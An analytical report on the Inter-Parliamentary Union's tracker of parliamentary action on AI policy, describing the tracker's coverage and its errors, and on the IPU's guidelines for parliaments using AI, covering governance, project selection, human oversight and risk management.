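# The Inter-Parliamentary Union's tracker of parliamentary action on AI and its guidelines for AI in parliaments

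## Who makes the tracker and the guidelines, and with what authority?

The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), founded in 1889 and based in Geneva, is the world organisation of national parliaments. It publishes a tracker and a set of guidelines on artificial intelligence (AI), neither of which has legal force. The tracker is a web page titled "Parliamentary actions on AI policy", where since February 2025 the IPU has recorded, by country, the bills, laws, inquiries, committees and debates through which parliaments respond to AI. The *Guidelines for AI in parliaments* (2024) is a handbook of more than 170 pages, with advice for parliaments on using AI in their own work.

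### The IPU and its members

The IPU counts 184 of the world's 189 national parliaments as members. The latest to join was the parliament of Naoero, the Pacific island state also known as Nauru, in October 2026, according to BGIPU (2026), the union's British group. The membership list that the IPU (2026) published after its April 2026 meeting in Istanbul had 183 names, but nine of those parliaments were suspended from all rights, and Afghanistan and Myanmar could attend only as observers without a vote. The United States is not a member, which is a considerable gap where AI is concerned, since many of the leading AI companies are American and Congress makes the federal law that applies to them.

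Under Article 1 of the IPU's *Statutes and Rules* (2025), the union works for peace and for "the solid establishment of representative institutions". Its tasks include helping parliaments exchange experience and adding to knowledge of how they work. The tracker and the guidelines both fit these tasks.

Under the same Statutes, the IPU can require little of its members. Its Assembly, where delegations of members of parliament (MPs) meet twice a year, "makes recommendations". Article 7 obliges members to put IPU resolutions before their parliaments, pass them to their governments, encourage action on them, and tell the IPU Secretariat "as often and fully as possible" what they did and with what results. The article sets no penalty for failing to do so, whereas a parliament whose arrears reach two full years of contributions normally loses its votes. Every member should therefore report regularly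 on what it has done about any IPU resolution on AI, but in practice each parliament decides how much to report.

Article 7 also covers only resolutions. The Guidelines are a publication, so even this soft duty does not apply to them, and a parliament that ignores them breaks no rule. This fits the IPU's strategy for 2027 to 2031, in which parliaments "lead their own development" and the union supplies tools, expertise and contact with other members (IPU, 2026).

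### Two roles towards AI

A parliament makes laws on AI and oversees the government's use of it. It is also an employer with thousands of documents to manage, and its staff may want to use AI themselves.

The debate on AI at the Istanbul meeting was almost entirely about the first capacity. A Mexican MP described the Olimpia Law, which treats digital violence as a crime and since 2024 has covered sexual deepfakes (realistic fabricated images) made with AI. Other examples included an Australian act on deepfake sexual material and South Africa's draft national AI policy. When the IPU launched the Guidelines, its examples of the second capacity were producing verbatim reports and subtitles, helping to draft bills and amendments, and analyzing large numbers of public submissions.

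The IPU divides its own work the same way. On policy, according to its page *Artificial intelligence*, it adopts resolutions, organises discussions, connects MPs from different countries and helps them build expertise. The tracker is part of this policy work. For AI inside parliaments, the IPU brings together the technical experts who lead that work in their own institutions, and the Guidelines came out of this collaboration.

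Parliaments' use of AI overlaps with their work on regulating it. An MP on a modernisation committee may have to decide whether the parliament should buy an AI system while also voting on a bill to regulate such systems. Martin Chungong, the IPU's Secretary General when the Guidelines came out, argued in a foreword that they could also help MPs with regulation by showing them responsible use first-hand. That is a reasonable hope, though MPs would need more than experience managing a transcription tool to regulate the company that built it.

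### The Centre for Innovation in Parliament

The technical experts meet through the Centre for Innovation in Parliament (CIP), a unit that the IPU set up in late 2018 to help parliaments with digital technology. The CIP works largely through hubs, which are networks of parliamentary staff hosted by a parliament or a partner organisation. Regional hubs bring together parliaments that are neighbours or share a language, and thematic hubs bring together people who work on the same technical subject.

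According to the IPU's account of the early hubs, Kenya's parliament began by signing a memorandum of understanding with the IPU, then invited IT officers, legal officers and clerks from East African parliaments to Nairobi in May 2019. After three days, the participants from Kenya and Uganda had agreed on terms of reference, a work plan and a budget, and they planned to invite other parliaments to join. Zambia's National Assembly took on a hub for Southern Africa and Chile's Chamber of Deputies took on one for Spanish-speaking Latin America, while the European Parliament ran a thematic hub on IT governance. Eight hubs were operating by August 2020, according to the Geneva Internet Platform's *Inter-Parliamentary Union*.

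Such networks can lapse. In August 2025 the planning group of the Southern African hub met to discuss restarting its exchanges and chose AI as the main subject, the IPU reported. The Pacific hub, which New Zealand had first agreed to host, held the first meeting of its relaunch in June 2025 with Fiji's parliament in charge. The International Parliament Engagement Network (IPEN), a body outside parliament, co-hosted a hub on public engagement from May 2022 until September 2025, IPEN records. A hub's output seems to depend heavily on the staff time its host can spare, and the Guidelines relied on one especially active host.

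The CIP also publishes the World e-Parliament Report, a survey of digital technology in parliaments, every two years. The 2026 edition draws on 118 parliaments and chambers in 89 countries and two supranational parliaments. The same community meets in person at the World e-Parliament Conference. The European Parliament co-hosted the latest one in Brussels on 17 and 18 November 2026, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU Parliament to host landmark e-parliament conference after 18-year hiatus* (2026). That month the IPU (2026) announced a new memorandum of understanding with the European Parliament, which had signed an earlier one on the IT governance hub in October 2020.

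### From open data to AI

The hub behind the Guidelines began as a group working on open data. In May 2019 Brazil's Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, hosted a five-day meeting in Brasília on the Inter-Parliamentary Open Data Cloud project. Staff came from eight other national parliaments, including those of Canada and Ukraine, and from the European and Pan-African Parliaments. They agreed on technical definitions for exchanging data and renamed the group the Open Data Hub, with the Cloud as its main project.

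The idea was to let an MP or a researcher search the legislation of many countries in one language. Each participating parliament would keep its own bills and laws as open data that followed a common model. Machine-learning software would translate the texts into English, and a website would let users search the translations, with dashboards to be added later. In December 2019 the hub published a proof of concept, which the IPU said showed that such a search was possible across texts from Brazil, Canada, Estonia, Spain and the European Parliament.

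Progress then slowed. The pandemic forced the hub to postpone a meeting planned for 2020 in Ottawa, and the IPU reported late that year that the hub had cut its short-term plans to promotional videos and a second online meeting. The project's website, which the Chamber of Deputies of Brazil runs, lists 12 parliaments in the hub but still only five in the prototype. A finished Cloud would have helped anyone compare laws on AI, or any other subject, across borders, and the tracker now meets a small part of that need.

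By April 2024 the network had become the Parliamentary Data Science Hub. The Chamber of Deputies still coordinates it, and much of its agenda now concerns AI. In June 2025 representatives of 17 parliaments met through the hub at the Dutch Senate in The Hague to compare their progress with AI. The IPU described them as moving from experiments towards planned use. The hub also arranged a webinar on AI governance for October 2025, based on the Guidelines, with speakers from Brazil, Italy, South Africa and the United Kingdom.

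### How the Guidelines came about

In April 2024 the Chamber of Deputies convened experts from parliaments and the IPU in Brasília to outline the guidelines. The IPU says on its *Brazil* page that the aim was a practical tool "written by parliaments, for parliaments". Three people edited the text: Patricia Gomes Rêgo de Almeida of the Chamber of Deputies, Ludovic Delépine of the European Parliament and Andy Williamson of the CIP. The IPU published the guidelines in December 2024, together with a first set of use cases, in which parliaments briefly describe single tasks that AI can support.

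The acknowledgements name 26 contributors. All but Williamson worked for a parliament. Six came from Brazil's Chamber of Deputies, three each from Italy and Spain, two each from Angola, Canada, Chile, the Netherlands and Norway, and one each from Austria, South Africa and the European Parliament. The group is knowledgeable but fairly narrow for a text meant to serve parliaments "of all sizes", and nobody on the list came from Asia, the Pacific or the Caribbean. The review was narrower still, as the five named reviewers were the three editors and two more CIP staff. Other people may have commented informally, but the acknowledgements mention no independent reviewer.

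Parliamentary staff wrote the Guidelines with the support of their institutions, and the IPU issued them, so the phrase "written by parliaments" needs some care. The text's authority comes from the staff's experience of running such projects. MPs did not debate and vote on it.

### What IPU members have decided about AI

Two months earlier, MPs did debate and vote on another text, the IPU resolution *The impact of artificial intelligence on democracy* (2024), which the IPU Assembly in Geneva adopted unanimously on 17 October 2024. The Canadian Group of the IPU reported in *The Canadian Group of the Inter-Parliamentary Union leads the Inter-Parliamentary Union's resolution* (2024) that Michelle Rempel Garner of Canada and Neema Lugangira of Tanzania presented it to more than 650 parliamentarians from 135 national parliaments. Delegations from 26 parliaments, including those of China, France,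 India and Russia, had submitted amendments to the draft, according to the IPU's compilation.

Most of the resolution's 25 operative paragraphs concern parliaments as lawmakers. The Assembly calls on them to adopt or maintain strong legal frameworks for AI and recommends that these include transparency requirements, accountability for those who use AI systems, and recourse for people whose rights the systems violate. It urges them to legislate against deepfake intimate images and to check existing laws for loopholes. It also wants parliaments to build their own competence through training, specialised bodies and "platforms for enhanced inter-parliamentary cooperation and sharing knowledge".

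The Assembly makes few requests of the IPU itself, and they are general. It invites the IPU to explore ways of giving parliaments a say in AI talks at multilateral organisations, and urges both the IPU and parliaments to keep attention on responsible AI, including through capacity-building. The IPU followed up the invitation in July 2026 by co-hosting a session on parliamentary oversight at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN event (IPU, 2026). The Assembly does not instruct the IPU to keep a record of parliamentary action or to write a handbook. Both are sensible readings of its general wishes, but the experts had outlined the Guidelines six months before the vote. Chungong's foreword presents the Guidelines as building on the resolution, which is fair as to content, but the resolution did not commission them.

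The second text is the IPU's *Kuala Lumpur Declaration* (2025), dated 30 November 2025. It came from a conference that the IPU convened with the Malaysian parliament, the Commonwealth Parliamentary Association and the United Nations Development Programme. More than 200 parliamentarians and staff from 65 countries signed it, some of them from devolved legislatures, so it expresses the signatories' views and is not a decision of the IPU Assembly. Its 13 recommendations cover both roles. According to the IPU's *Global legislators call for AI guardrails*, parliaments should assess their own readiness for AI, adopt a strategy, review laws on data protection, privacy and cybersecurity, and set common rules against misinformation. At the same conference, the CIP released its Maturity Framework, a companion to the Guidelines for assessing a parliament's progress with AI.

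The participants in Kuala Lumpur went further than the Assembly on sharing information by asking every parliament to send a progress update by 1 June 2026, though parliaments could still decline. The updates were for a global status report planned for August.

The IPU's Standing Committee on Democracy and Human Rights adopted the motion *Advancing parliamentary action on artificial intelligence* (2026) by acclamation in Istanbul on 18 April 2026. A committee's motion carries less weight than a resolution of the whole Assembly. The committee calls on member parliaments to take steps to implement the Kuala Lumpur recommendations, name MPs and staff for exchanges on AI policy, engage in international AI governance, and strengthen their capacity. The call to strengthen capacity includes responsible use of AI tools "within their institutions", which is the subject of the Guidelines, though the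 motion does not mention them by name.

The committee comes closest to addressing the tracker in the preamble, where it says that regularly sharing information on what different parliaments have done is essential if all of them are to carry out their functions in relation to AI. The MPs and staff whom parliaments name are to stay in regular contact with the IPU Secretariat so that parliaments can share experience. This gives the tracker a clear purpose and, if parliaments respond, gives those who compile it people to ask for information. The committee sets no deadline or format for what these contacts should send.

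## What does the tracker record, and how far can it be relied on?

The tracker is useful for finding out whether a parliament has taken up AI, and roughly how, but it is a poor guide to a bill's current status because the IPU adds new events to its entries more reliably than it corrects old ones.

### How the IPU compiles it

According to *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025), the IPU takes its information from parliaments and updates it every month. Readers can email corrections or additions to an address on the page. The countries appear in roughly alphabetical order, each with a few paragraphs of prose. The entries have no separate fields for a bill's status, date or subject.

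The IPU does not explain how it gets the tracker's information. If parliamentary staff send in their own news, they may leave out bills that failed. If IPU staff read parliaments' websites instead, they may miss bills because the sites are in dozens of languages.

The tracker has a standing note on the European Union (EU). The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, reduces the need for further national laws, though some members' parliaments have taken up specific issues such as deepfakes and AI in public services. A short entry for an EU country therefore does not show that its parliament has been inactive. Nineteen of the 27 EU members have an entry, and 13 of those entries refer to the note.

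The tracker covered 37 countries in June 2025, according to the IPU conference report *The role of parliaments in shaping our digital future*, and 57 by that December, according to a press release that BGIPU reprinted. The IPU counted 67 in April 2026 and 68 on 25 May 2026, a little over a third of the world's national parliaments. The tracker includes the US Congress, which is not an IPU member.

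The IPU is still filling in older events, so these figures do not measure how fast parliaments are taking up AI. El Salvador was on its list of parliaments "added or updated" in April 2026, but the country's entry covers only a law from February 2025. Chile and Spain were on the same list, and neither entry has an event from 2026. Some of the growth does reflect new activity, such as Jamaica's entry, which consists of one bill that the House of Representatives passed in February 2026. The IPU does not publish the month in which each country joined, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the increase is new activity.

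### One entry in detail

The tracker's format works best in the entry for the Republic of Korea, which begins with 19 AI bills that the National Assembly reviewed, merged and adopted as one law in December 2024. The law provides for a government plan for AI development, a National AI Committee, an AI safety research institute and ethical principles. It also regulates "high-impact" AI and generative AI, which produces text, images or sound.

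The entry then lists narrower measures, mostly from 2026. They include bills on AI in defence (January), on removing deepfakes and helping small firms adopt AI (both February), and on protecting young people who use "relational" AI services (March), presumably companion chatbots. In March the Assembly also made AI literacy and ethics a basic aim of national education policy. The entry ends with three reports by the National Assembly Research Service, the parliament's research body, and a mention of a cross-party AI forum. One report set out what the country needed in place before the main law took effect in January 2026.

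The Korean entry lets a reader follow the sequence from a general law to specific bills and see what research was available to parliament, which would be hard to learn from a list of statutes. But it doesn't name the main law and gives little detail on what companies have to do under it. The IPU's conference report identifies the law as the Framework Act on AI and describes duties to disclose and label AI systems in advance, backed by administrative penalties. The IPU updated the Korean entry in May 2026, four months after the law was due to take effect, but the entry still contained nothing about what had happened since.

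### What counts as an action

The IPU defines parliamentary action on AI broadly, as "legislative reviews, reports, resolutions, inquiries, working groups and policy discussions". The tracker includes a Jamaican bill that a search for "artificial intelligence" would have missed, because its text does not mention AI. The bill creates an offence of publishing intimate images without consent. During the debate, members raised the missing reference to AI and deepfakes, then settled on technology-neutral wording that covers a deepfake however it is made. It seems right to include the bill, since parliament considered AI and made a choice about it.

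New Zealand's entry has one substantive item, a bill on deepfakes from May 2025. The other is a September 2024 talk, suggested by the US Embassy, between the parliament's North America friendship group and an American AI expert. It could arguably count as a policy discussion. The Swiss entry lists two motions that the National Council adopted in September 2025, on copyright and on manipulated images, and a cross-party group on digital policy. It also lists an exhibition on art and AI at the parliament's open day, which is public relations and hard to fit under any of the IPU's headings.

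Dropping the talk and the exhibition would not change the number of countries, because both parliaments have done more than that. But each country counts equally, even though their records are very unequal. Senegal, included for a cross-party network on internet governance and AI, counts as much as Korea.

The tracker also does not clearly separate the work of parliaments from that of governments. Much of China's entry concerns the premier's annual work report and the 2023 rules on generative AI, which, as the IPU notes, government agencies issued without a formal act of the legislature. The US entry includes presidential executive orders and a count of the states with AI laws or resolutions. This context is useful, but readers who want to know what a parliament itself did have to separate it out.

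### What the entries show

The most ambitious items are general laws on AI. By a count of the May 2026 entries, seven countries' parliaments had passed one: El Salvador, Italy, Japan, Kazakhstan, Peru, the Republic of Korea and Viet Nam. The laws in El Salvador and Peru mainly promote AI, while Japan's lets the government investigate misuse and publish the names of companies. Viet Nam's requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with AI and to label what it generates.

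Many more general bills were still pending. A good number of them were "risk-based", meaning that the rules get stricter as the possible harm grows. The EU AI Act works this way, and the IPU credits it with influencing bills outside Europe, including in Morocco and Peru. Brazil's Senate passed a risk-based bill in December 2024 and Chile's Chamber of Deputies passed one in October 2025, but each still needed approval from the other chamber. Kenya's Senate began debating one in February 2026.

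Deepfakes come up in 25 of the 68 entries. Cyprus has banned sharing AI-generated imitations of people without their consent, and Latvia has made it a crime to use deepfakes to influence elections. In Denmark and Norway, the political parties agreed among themselves to limit their use of deepfakes. The United States passed the Take It Down Act in 2025, which requires social media platforms to remove sexual deepfakes and other intimate images shared without consent.

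Child protection is a more recent theme. Bills from early 2026 in Argentina and Ecuador would require age checks and restrict how platforms use algorithms to keep children hooked. Chile adopted a law on children's safety online in September 2025, and in March 2026 a committee of India's upper house proposed that the government assess how AI systems affect children's rights.

Parliaments have also set up new bodies. Eleven countries' entries include a committee, subcommittee or commission with AI in its title, though a few of these have finished their work. Malta's House of Representatives approved a standing committee on information technology and AI in July 2025, and by early 2026 it was hearing government and academic witnesses on digital education. Ireland's Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence examines the use of AI across all departments and has an initial term of two and a half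 years, according to the IPU's *Contrôle parlementaire en matière d'IA* (2026), a summary of a webinar on oversight. Most committees shadow a single ministry. In its first interim report, in December 2025, the Irish committee asked for mandatory impact assessments of high-risk AI systems.

### Extreme risks

None of the 68 entries mentions catastrophic risks from AI or the possibility of humans losing control of it. Only the US entry mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. It does so in connection with a commission that urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AGI. Ecuador's entry comes closest to a concern about control, reporting that participants in a discussion of the AI bill stressed that AI should not act as an autonomous power.

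The IPU's own material is very different. On its AI page the IPU lists "potential extinction-level events" among the risks, and in 2026 it published an issue brief entitled *Democratic control of artificial intelligence*, on practical steps that lawmakers can take against extreme risks. It also organised a webinar on the subject. The announcement, the IPU's *Extreme risks from AI*, sets out four areas of concern:

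- offensive cyber capabilities, including risks to the command of nuclear weapons;
- help for non-experts in developing biological and chemical weapons;
- manipulation on a scale that could undermine democracy;
- loss of human control over highly autonomous systems.

The webinar was about where parliaments should set limits, and its background reading included a call for an international agreement to ban some AI uses and capabilities.

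Timing may explain part of the gap. Lori Trahan, a member of the US House of Representatives who spoke at the webinar, is a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a bill on oversight of advanced AI. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported in 2026 that Senator Bernie Sanders was planning a bill to ban AI labs from developing superintelligence, citing the news site Semafor. The US entry in the tracker's May 2026 edition had no event later than August 2025, so anything Congress did on the subject in the following nine months would be missing from it.

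Many entries are old, so a subject's absence from the tracker is weak evidence that parliaments have neglected it. Still, the tracker has 25 entries for deepfakes and none for catastrophic risk. A difference that large probably reflects what parliaments had been working on, which was mostly harm that had already reached their voters.

### Errors and missing dates

The most serious mistake is in the Canadian entry. The IPU describes a House of Commons committee as still discussing Bill C-27, which contained a proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The bill died when prorogation ended the parliamentary session on 6 January 2025, a month before the IPU compiled the tracker's first edition. The IPU listed Canada among the parliaments it had added or updated in April 2026, and the entry does cover a committee hearing from that February, but it still lists the dead bill first. In the British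 entry, by contrast, the IPU records that a private member's bill on AI fell when Parliament dissolved before the 2024 election, and that its sponsor reintroduced it in March 2025.

The tracker's US entry still includes a sentence saying that the Trump administration "is expected to announce a new policy framework soon". The sentence appears to date from early 2025, and the IPU has added later events around it without updating it. The White House released a National Policy Framework, a set of proposals for Congress, in March 2026, according to Aipolis' *A Framework for Federal AI Policy*.

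The tracker's entry for South Africa was out of date by the IPU's own account. The edition of 25 May 2026 described the country's draft AI policy as on its way to Cabinet approval and public consultation. Five days earlier, Khusela Sangoni, who chairs the responsible committee in South Africa's National Assembly, had told the IPU's webinar that the government had already published the draft for consultation and then withdrawn it. Members of the public had objected, among other things, that parts of the policy read as if somebody had used AI to write them.

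The summary of that webinar also gives November 2024 as the date Ireland set up its AI committee, while the tracker gives May 2025. The tracker is probably right, because Ireland held a general election at the end of November 2024 and the new parliament had to form its committees afterwards.

Other faults are cosmetic. Argentina's entry contains the same passage about a resolution on the security ministry twice. The repetition was there in April 2026 and was still there after an update in May, which suggests that whoever updates an entry does not always reread the existing text. Brazil's entry repeats its account of a new committee and its hearings, and Japan's contains a stray marker that looks like the remains of an editor's comment.

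Missing dates make all of this harder to detect. The IPU says on the page that it will date later updates for each parliament, but no entry in the May 2026 edition has an update date. The only guide is the list of that month's additions and updates at the top of the page, which the next edition replaces. In Ireland's entry, for example, a bill to apply the EU AI Act is due "later this year". That phrase was probably written in 2025, but the same entry includes events from January 2026, so a reader could easily take it to mean 2026.

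Only 18 of the 68 entries include anything that happened in 2026. Some of the other 50 parliaments may have done nothing new, but several entries list bills from 2024 or early 2025 as "currently" under review, and without a date it is hard to tell whether that is still true. The IPU could easily date each entry, which would at least let readers judge how far to trust it.

### How people have used it

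The IPU has mostly used the tracker as a source of examples. By March 2025, a month after the first edition, it was listing the tracker among the resources for a session on following up the 2024 resolution. The conference report on digital policy sorts a selection of the tracker's examples by purpose, such as aligning national rules with international standards or combating harm from new technology. This makes countries easier to compare than on the tracker, where Bahrain's law on manipulated content and Singapore's law on election deepfakes are dozens of entries apart. The report also links to bills and committee pages, so readers can check the examples.

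At the Kuala Lumpur conference in November 2025, participants in a session on lawmaking and oversight could use a handout of examples from the tracker, meant to help them find legislative approaches and oversight mechanisms that might suit their own countries. The tracker works well for this purpose because an MP looking for ideas can learn from a bill whether or not it passed. Relying on a bill's listed status is riskier, since an MP who copied the Canadian entry into a speech would be citing a bill that no longer exists.

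The oversight webinar of May 2026 also drew on the tracker, according to the IPU, which introduced the event by saying that more than 60 parliaments had acted on AI. Digital Watch's *IPU webinar explores parliamentary action on AI* described the aim as helping participants find practical steps to strengthen oversight in their own institutions. The case studies were South Africa and Ireland. The speakers gave details that the tracker lacked, including why the South African draft failed. Such meetings could be a good source of corrections if the IPU passed them on to whoever edits the entries.

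### Other trackers

Digital Policy Alert, which follows digital policy of all kinds, has a more structured *Activity Tracker*. Each item lists the date of the latest event, a status, the body responsible, the policy area and the economic activity concerned. For instance, the declaration from the AI summit in New Delhi has the status "adopted" and the date 20 February 2026. Users can sort and count the entries, and can tell from an old date that an item may be out of date. The format suits policy changes better than committee hearings or seminars for MPs, which are a large part of what the IPU records.

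The AI policy database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, focuses on governments, collecting national strategies, funding programmes and regulations. It is the better source for a country's AI policy as a whole. The IPU's tracker is better for finding out how a parliament questioned that policy, who gave evidence and which proposals its members put forward. For an overview of parliaments' own priorities on AI and the help they need, UNDP's *Parliaments and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more direct than either.

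None of them replaces a parliament's own website for checking the current status of a bill. The IPU's tracker is most useful for finding bills that a researcher or an MP does not yet know about.

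## What do the guidelines tell a parliament to do?

The IPU advises parliaments to decide who is responsible for AI, set rules for it, train their staff, and then start with small projects whose results people check. Most of this advice would suit any public body. The procedures for choosing projects and assessing their risks are the most useful part, but they have several gaps that a parliament has to fill itself.

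### Structure and central rule

The handbook has 14 guidelines in three groups. Four guidelines on key concepts explain what AI could do for a parliament, its risks, the outside standards that may apply, and cooperation between parliaments. Five on strategy cover governance, bias, ethics, AI features in off-the-shelf software, and training. The other five, on planning and implementation, cover project selection, data, security, risk and systems development.

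The IPU wrote the guidelines for MPs, senior managers and the staff who put AI into practice, and published a short summary for each audience. *Key points for senior parliamentary managers* concentrates on resources, responsibilities and organisational change, while *Key points for parliamentary IT managers* covers infrastructure and security. *Key points for MPs* includes only five of the eight ethical principles in the full guidelines. It leaves out robustness and safety, societal and environmental well-being, and intellectual property, although it mentions cybersecurity among the risks.

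The central rule is that AI should augment human judgement, not replace it. In his foreword, which also appears in the IPU's *About the Guidelines*, Chungong calls this the most important point, particularly for democratic deliberation and decisions. The rule still allows automation, and the IPU suggests automating routine work such as scheduling meetings. The IPU describes four levels of automation: people do a task alone, AI assists them, AI does most of the task and makes suggestions, or AI does all of it without human intervention.

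### The order of work

The chapters on governance set out a sequence:

1. **A governing body.** Senior leaders, lawyers, IT staff and the units that will use AI either add AI to an existing board's duties or create a new board. The board approves the policy and strategy, manages the budget, supervises projects and deals with ethical problems.
2. **A policy and a code of ethics.** A working group drafts the policy, which covers responsibilities, prohibited uses and the uses that need approval. The code explains the parliament's ethical principles with real examples.
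3. **A strategy and training.** The strategy links measurable goals to specific projects. Staff learn to work with data before they learn about AI, because an AI system depends on the quality of its data.
4. **Small pilots.** Each has a limited scope and criteria for success. The IPU accepts that some will fail.

The order of the steps is less strict than it looks. Depending on the chapter, the "first step" is to find out where AI could help, assemble a team, or set up a governance structure. The IPU's *Risks and challenges for parliaments* lists creating a "lab environment" for safe experiments as the first step. A parliament could reasonably test AI summaries of published debates while its board was still drafting the policy, and the results would probably improve the policy.

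The IPU advises against banning generative AI outright, because staff may then use it on their own devices. This would be "shadow AI", meaning generative AI used without approval and outside the institution's IT and security arrangements. A clerk who pastes a confidential draft into a free chatbot could leak it, and the parliament might never find out. The IPU gives no figures on how common this is, but the reasoning is plausible. A ban would also be hard to enforce now that Microsoft 365 and Google Docs have AI features. A policy can still rule out particular uses, and the IPU suggests listing the types of document that staff may not write with generative AI. When staff use it, they should label the document with the tool and version.

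### Choosing projects

An example invented for this report shows how the procedures fit together. A parliament expects 20,000 public submissions on a housing bill, and a committee's clerks want an AI tool that groups them by theme. The IPU lists this as a possible use and says AI could be "highly effective" at it.

The clerks would first test their proposal against seven criteria:

| Criterion | Question | Submissions tool (illustration) |
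|---|---|---|
| Strategic alignment | Does the project serve the parliament's goals? | Yes, if public participation is one of them |
| Measurable impact | Can the parliament measure the benefit? | Hours saved, and how often the tool agrees with clerks |
| Augment or replace | Does it help staff or only replace manual work? | Clerks still read submissions and write the report |
| Nature of the problem | Does the problem suit AI? | Yes, finding themes in a large body of text does |
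| Data availability | Does the parliament have good enough data? | Mostly, but staff must scan handwritten letters |
| Technological capability and skills | Can it build, run and expand the system? | Yes, with outside help for testing |
| Ethical considerations | Has it dealt with bias, privacy and transparency? | Not yet: submissions contain names and political opinions |

The IPU does not weight the criteria. It uses the first six to rank projects, but its wording on ethics is closer to a condition, since parliaments should "ensure" they have evaluated ethical issues thoroughly. High scores on the other criteria should therefore not make up for an unsolved privacy problem.

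The parliament then compares its candidate projects on resources, risks, timing and support, and considers whether any project depends on another. For example, the submissions tool might have to wait for a project to digitise paper letters.

### Dividing the work between people and AI

For managing its projects, a parliament can use the STEP approach, which stands for segmentation, transition, education and performance evaluation.

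In **segmentation**, staff sort their tasks into three classes: those AI cannot or should not do, those it can help staff with, and those it can do alone. For the housing bill, MPs would decide without AI which arguments justify an amendment. AI would help clerks group the submissions, and it could send acknowledgements by itself. Sorting individual tasks is more useful than asking whether the committee should use AI for submissions in general. The IPU wants staff to lead the sorting, because they know the work, and to try out tools before the parliament adopts them widely.

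**Transition** deals with the time AI frees up. The IPU defines "job elimination" as moving resources to other functions, though the term suggests redundancy. In "job upgrading", AI supports tasks that more senior staff used to do. "Job deepening" gives people time for more valuable work or for learning, so the clerks could spend longer on submissions that fit no theme.

**Education** covers skills such as writing prompts and judging a system's output. The clerks would also need to know about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's conclusion over a person's analysis.

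**Performance evaluation** covers both the system and the staff. The IPU suggests that annual staff appraisals consider speed, efficiency, accuracy and creativity. Appraising speed could backfire, because it gives clerks a reason to accept the tool's groups without checking them. The parliament would do better to credit clerks for the errors they find.

### Ethical principles and human oversight

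The IPU offers eight principles as a model for a parliament's code of ethics. They are privacy, transparency, accountability, fairness (including non-discrimination), robustness and safety, human autonomy and oversight, the well-being of society and the environment, and respect for intellectual property.

Several of the principles lead to specific duties in the example. For privacy, the data protection officer and senior decision-makers would have to approve the use of personal data. For transparency, the parliament would tell people that AI helps sort their submissions. For accountability, named people would be responsible at each stage, from planning until the parliament retires the tool. For environmental well-being, the parliament would favour environmentally responsible suppliers.

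The IPU describes three models of human oversight:

- **Human-in-the-loop:** a person mediates every decision the system makes. A clerk would confirm or change the theme of each submission.
- **Human-on-the-loop:** people can intervene while developing the system, then monitor it in use. Clerks would approve the list of themes and later check a sample.
- **Human-in-command:** people also consider the system's wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and may ask the public for its views. The committee would ask whether citizens accept having software sort their opinions.

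The choice depends on the risk, and the IPU acknowledges that human-in-the-loop is not always feasible for large volumes. With 20,000 submissions, human-on-the-loop is more realistic, but the clerks should include every language in the sample they check. If 100 submissions were in a minority language, a random sample of 500 would include only two or three of them, and the clerks could easily miss that the tool handled the language badly. They could also keep a person in the loop for any submission that the tool marks as irrelevant.

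### Assessing and responding to risk

The IPU's *Risk management* provides for a questionnaire at each of three stages. "Business" managers and staff work in the unit that needs the system, in this case the committee's secretariat.

| Stage | Who completes the questionnaire | A sample question, paraphrased | Possible outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Business managers and the IT unit | Could the project harm anyone? | Approve or refuse |
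| Development | Development team and business staff | Could someone re-identify people from the data? | Continue, suspend or cancel |
| Operation | Business and IT staff | Has anything changed since development? | Keep, correct or withdraw |

At the authorisation stage, the clerks might answer that the tool could harm people with unusual arguments, whose submissions might be overlooked in a large group. During development, the team would review these answers with each new version. Once the tool was in use, staff might find that an organised campaign was sending thousands of AI-written submissions. The IPU warns that groups may target such systems to distort the picture of public opinion.

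As a minimum, parliaments should put a system into use only after a basic assessment has shown that its risks are low or under control and that the benefits outweigh them. There are four ways to respond to a risk:

- **Avoid:** give up the activity that causes it, for example by keeping confidential evidence out of the tool.
- **Reduce:** make harm less likely or less serious, for example by removing names before processing.
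- **Transfer:** pass the risk to an insurer or a better-equipped company. A contractor could host the data, though the public would still blame the parliament for a leak.
- **Accept:** take no action because the risk is low and a remedy would cost more than the likely damage. An occasional submission under the wrong theme might qualify.

### Who can stop a project

At the authorisation stage, the parliament's governing body for AI decides whether to admit the project. Once a system is running, a post or body named in the AI policy should have the power to withdraw it if it cannot meet the parliament's standards. The data protection officer could also block the submissions tool by refusing to approve its use of personal data.

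Responsibility is less clear during development. The IPU says that unacceptable risks can interrupt a project, and that project managers, IT committees, corporate committees and senior decision-makers all help manage risk. It does not say which of them makes the final decision. The governing body is the obvious choice, since it supervises projects from start to finish. A parliament should settle this in advance, because a team that has spent most of its budget may not want to recommend cancelling. The IPU warns of the "sunk cost fallacy", in which people continue a project because of what they have already put into it.

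A parliament also has to be able to stop using a system in practice, so the IPU recommends introducing it gradually and keeping a way back to the previous arrangement. For the committee, this would mean starting with a few hundred submissions and making sure the clerks could still sort the rest by hand.

### Problems in the text

The IPU tells parliaments to be "extremely cautious" about bringing AI into core legislative systems, but it also lists analysing the impact of bills, comparing them with existing laws and matching amendments to them as potential uses. These positions are partly compatible, since many of the listed uses are untried and a researcher can analyse a copy of a bill without connecting AI to the system that holds the official text. However, the IPU does not define a core system, and an impact analysis can sway a vote even if the software has no access to the official text.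 Parliaments should be just as cautious about tools that influence MPs' decisions.

The advice on social media has a similar problem. The IPU warns of psychological profiling and of "behavioural nudging", which subtly influences people's opinions and actions, and says that AI systems must not profile individuals by their behaviour. But it also suggests monitoring what people online think of bills and MPs with sentiment analysis, which estimates whether a text is favourable or hostile. A parliament could follow the rule by counting opinions without recording who holds them, but the IPU does not require this. The results could also mislead MPs. The IPU's chapter on bias notes that samples of volunteers overrepresent people with strong opinions, and people who post about a bill have likewise chosen to take part. The IPU does say that such tools should not crowd out direct contact with constituents.

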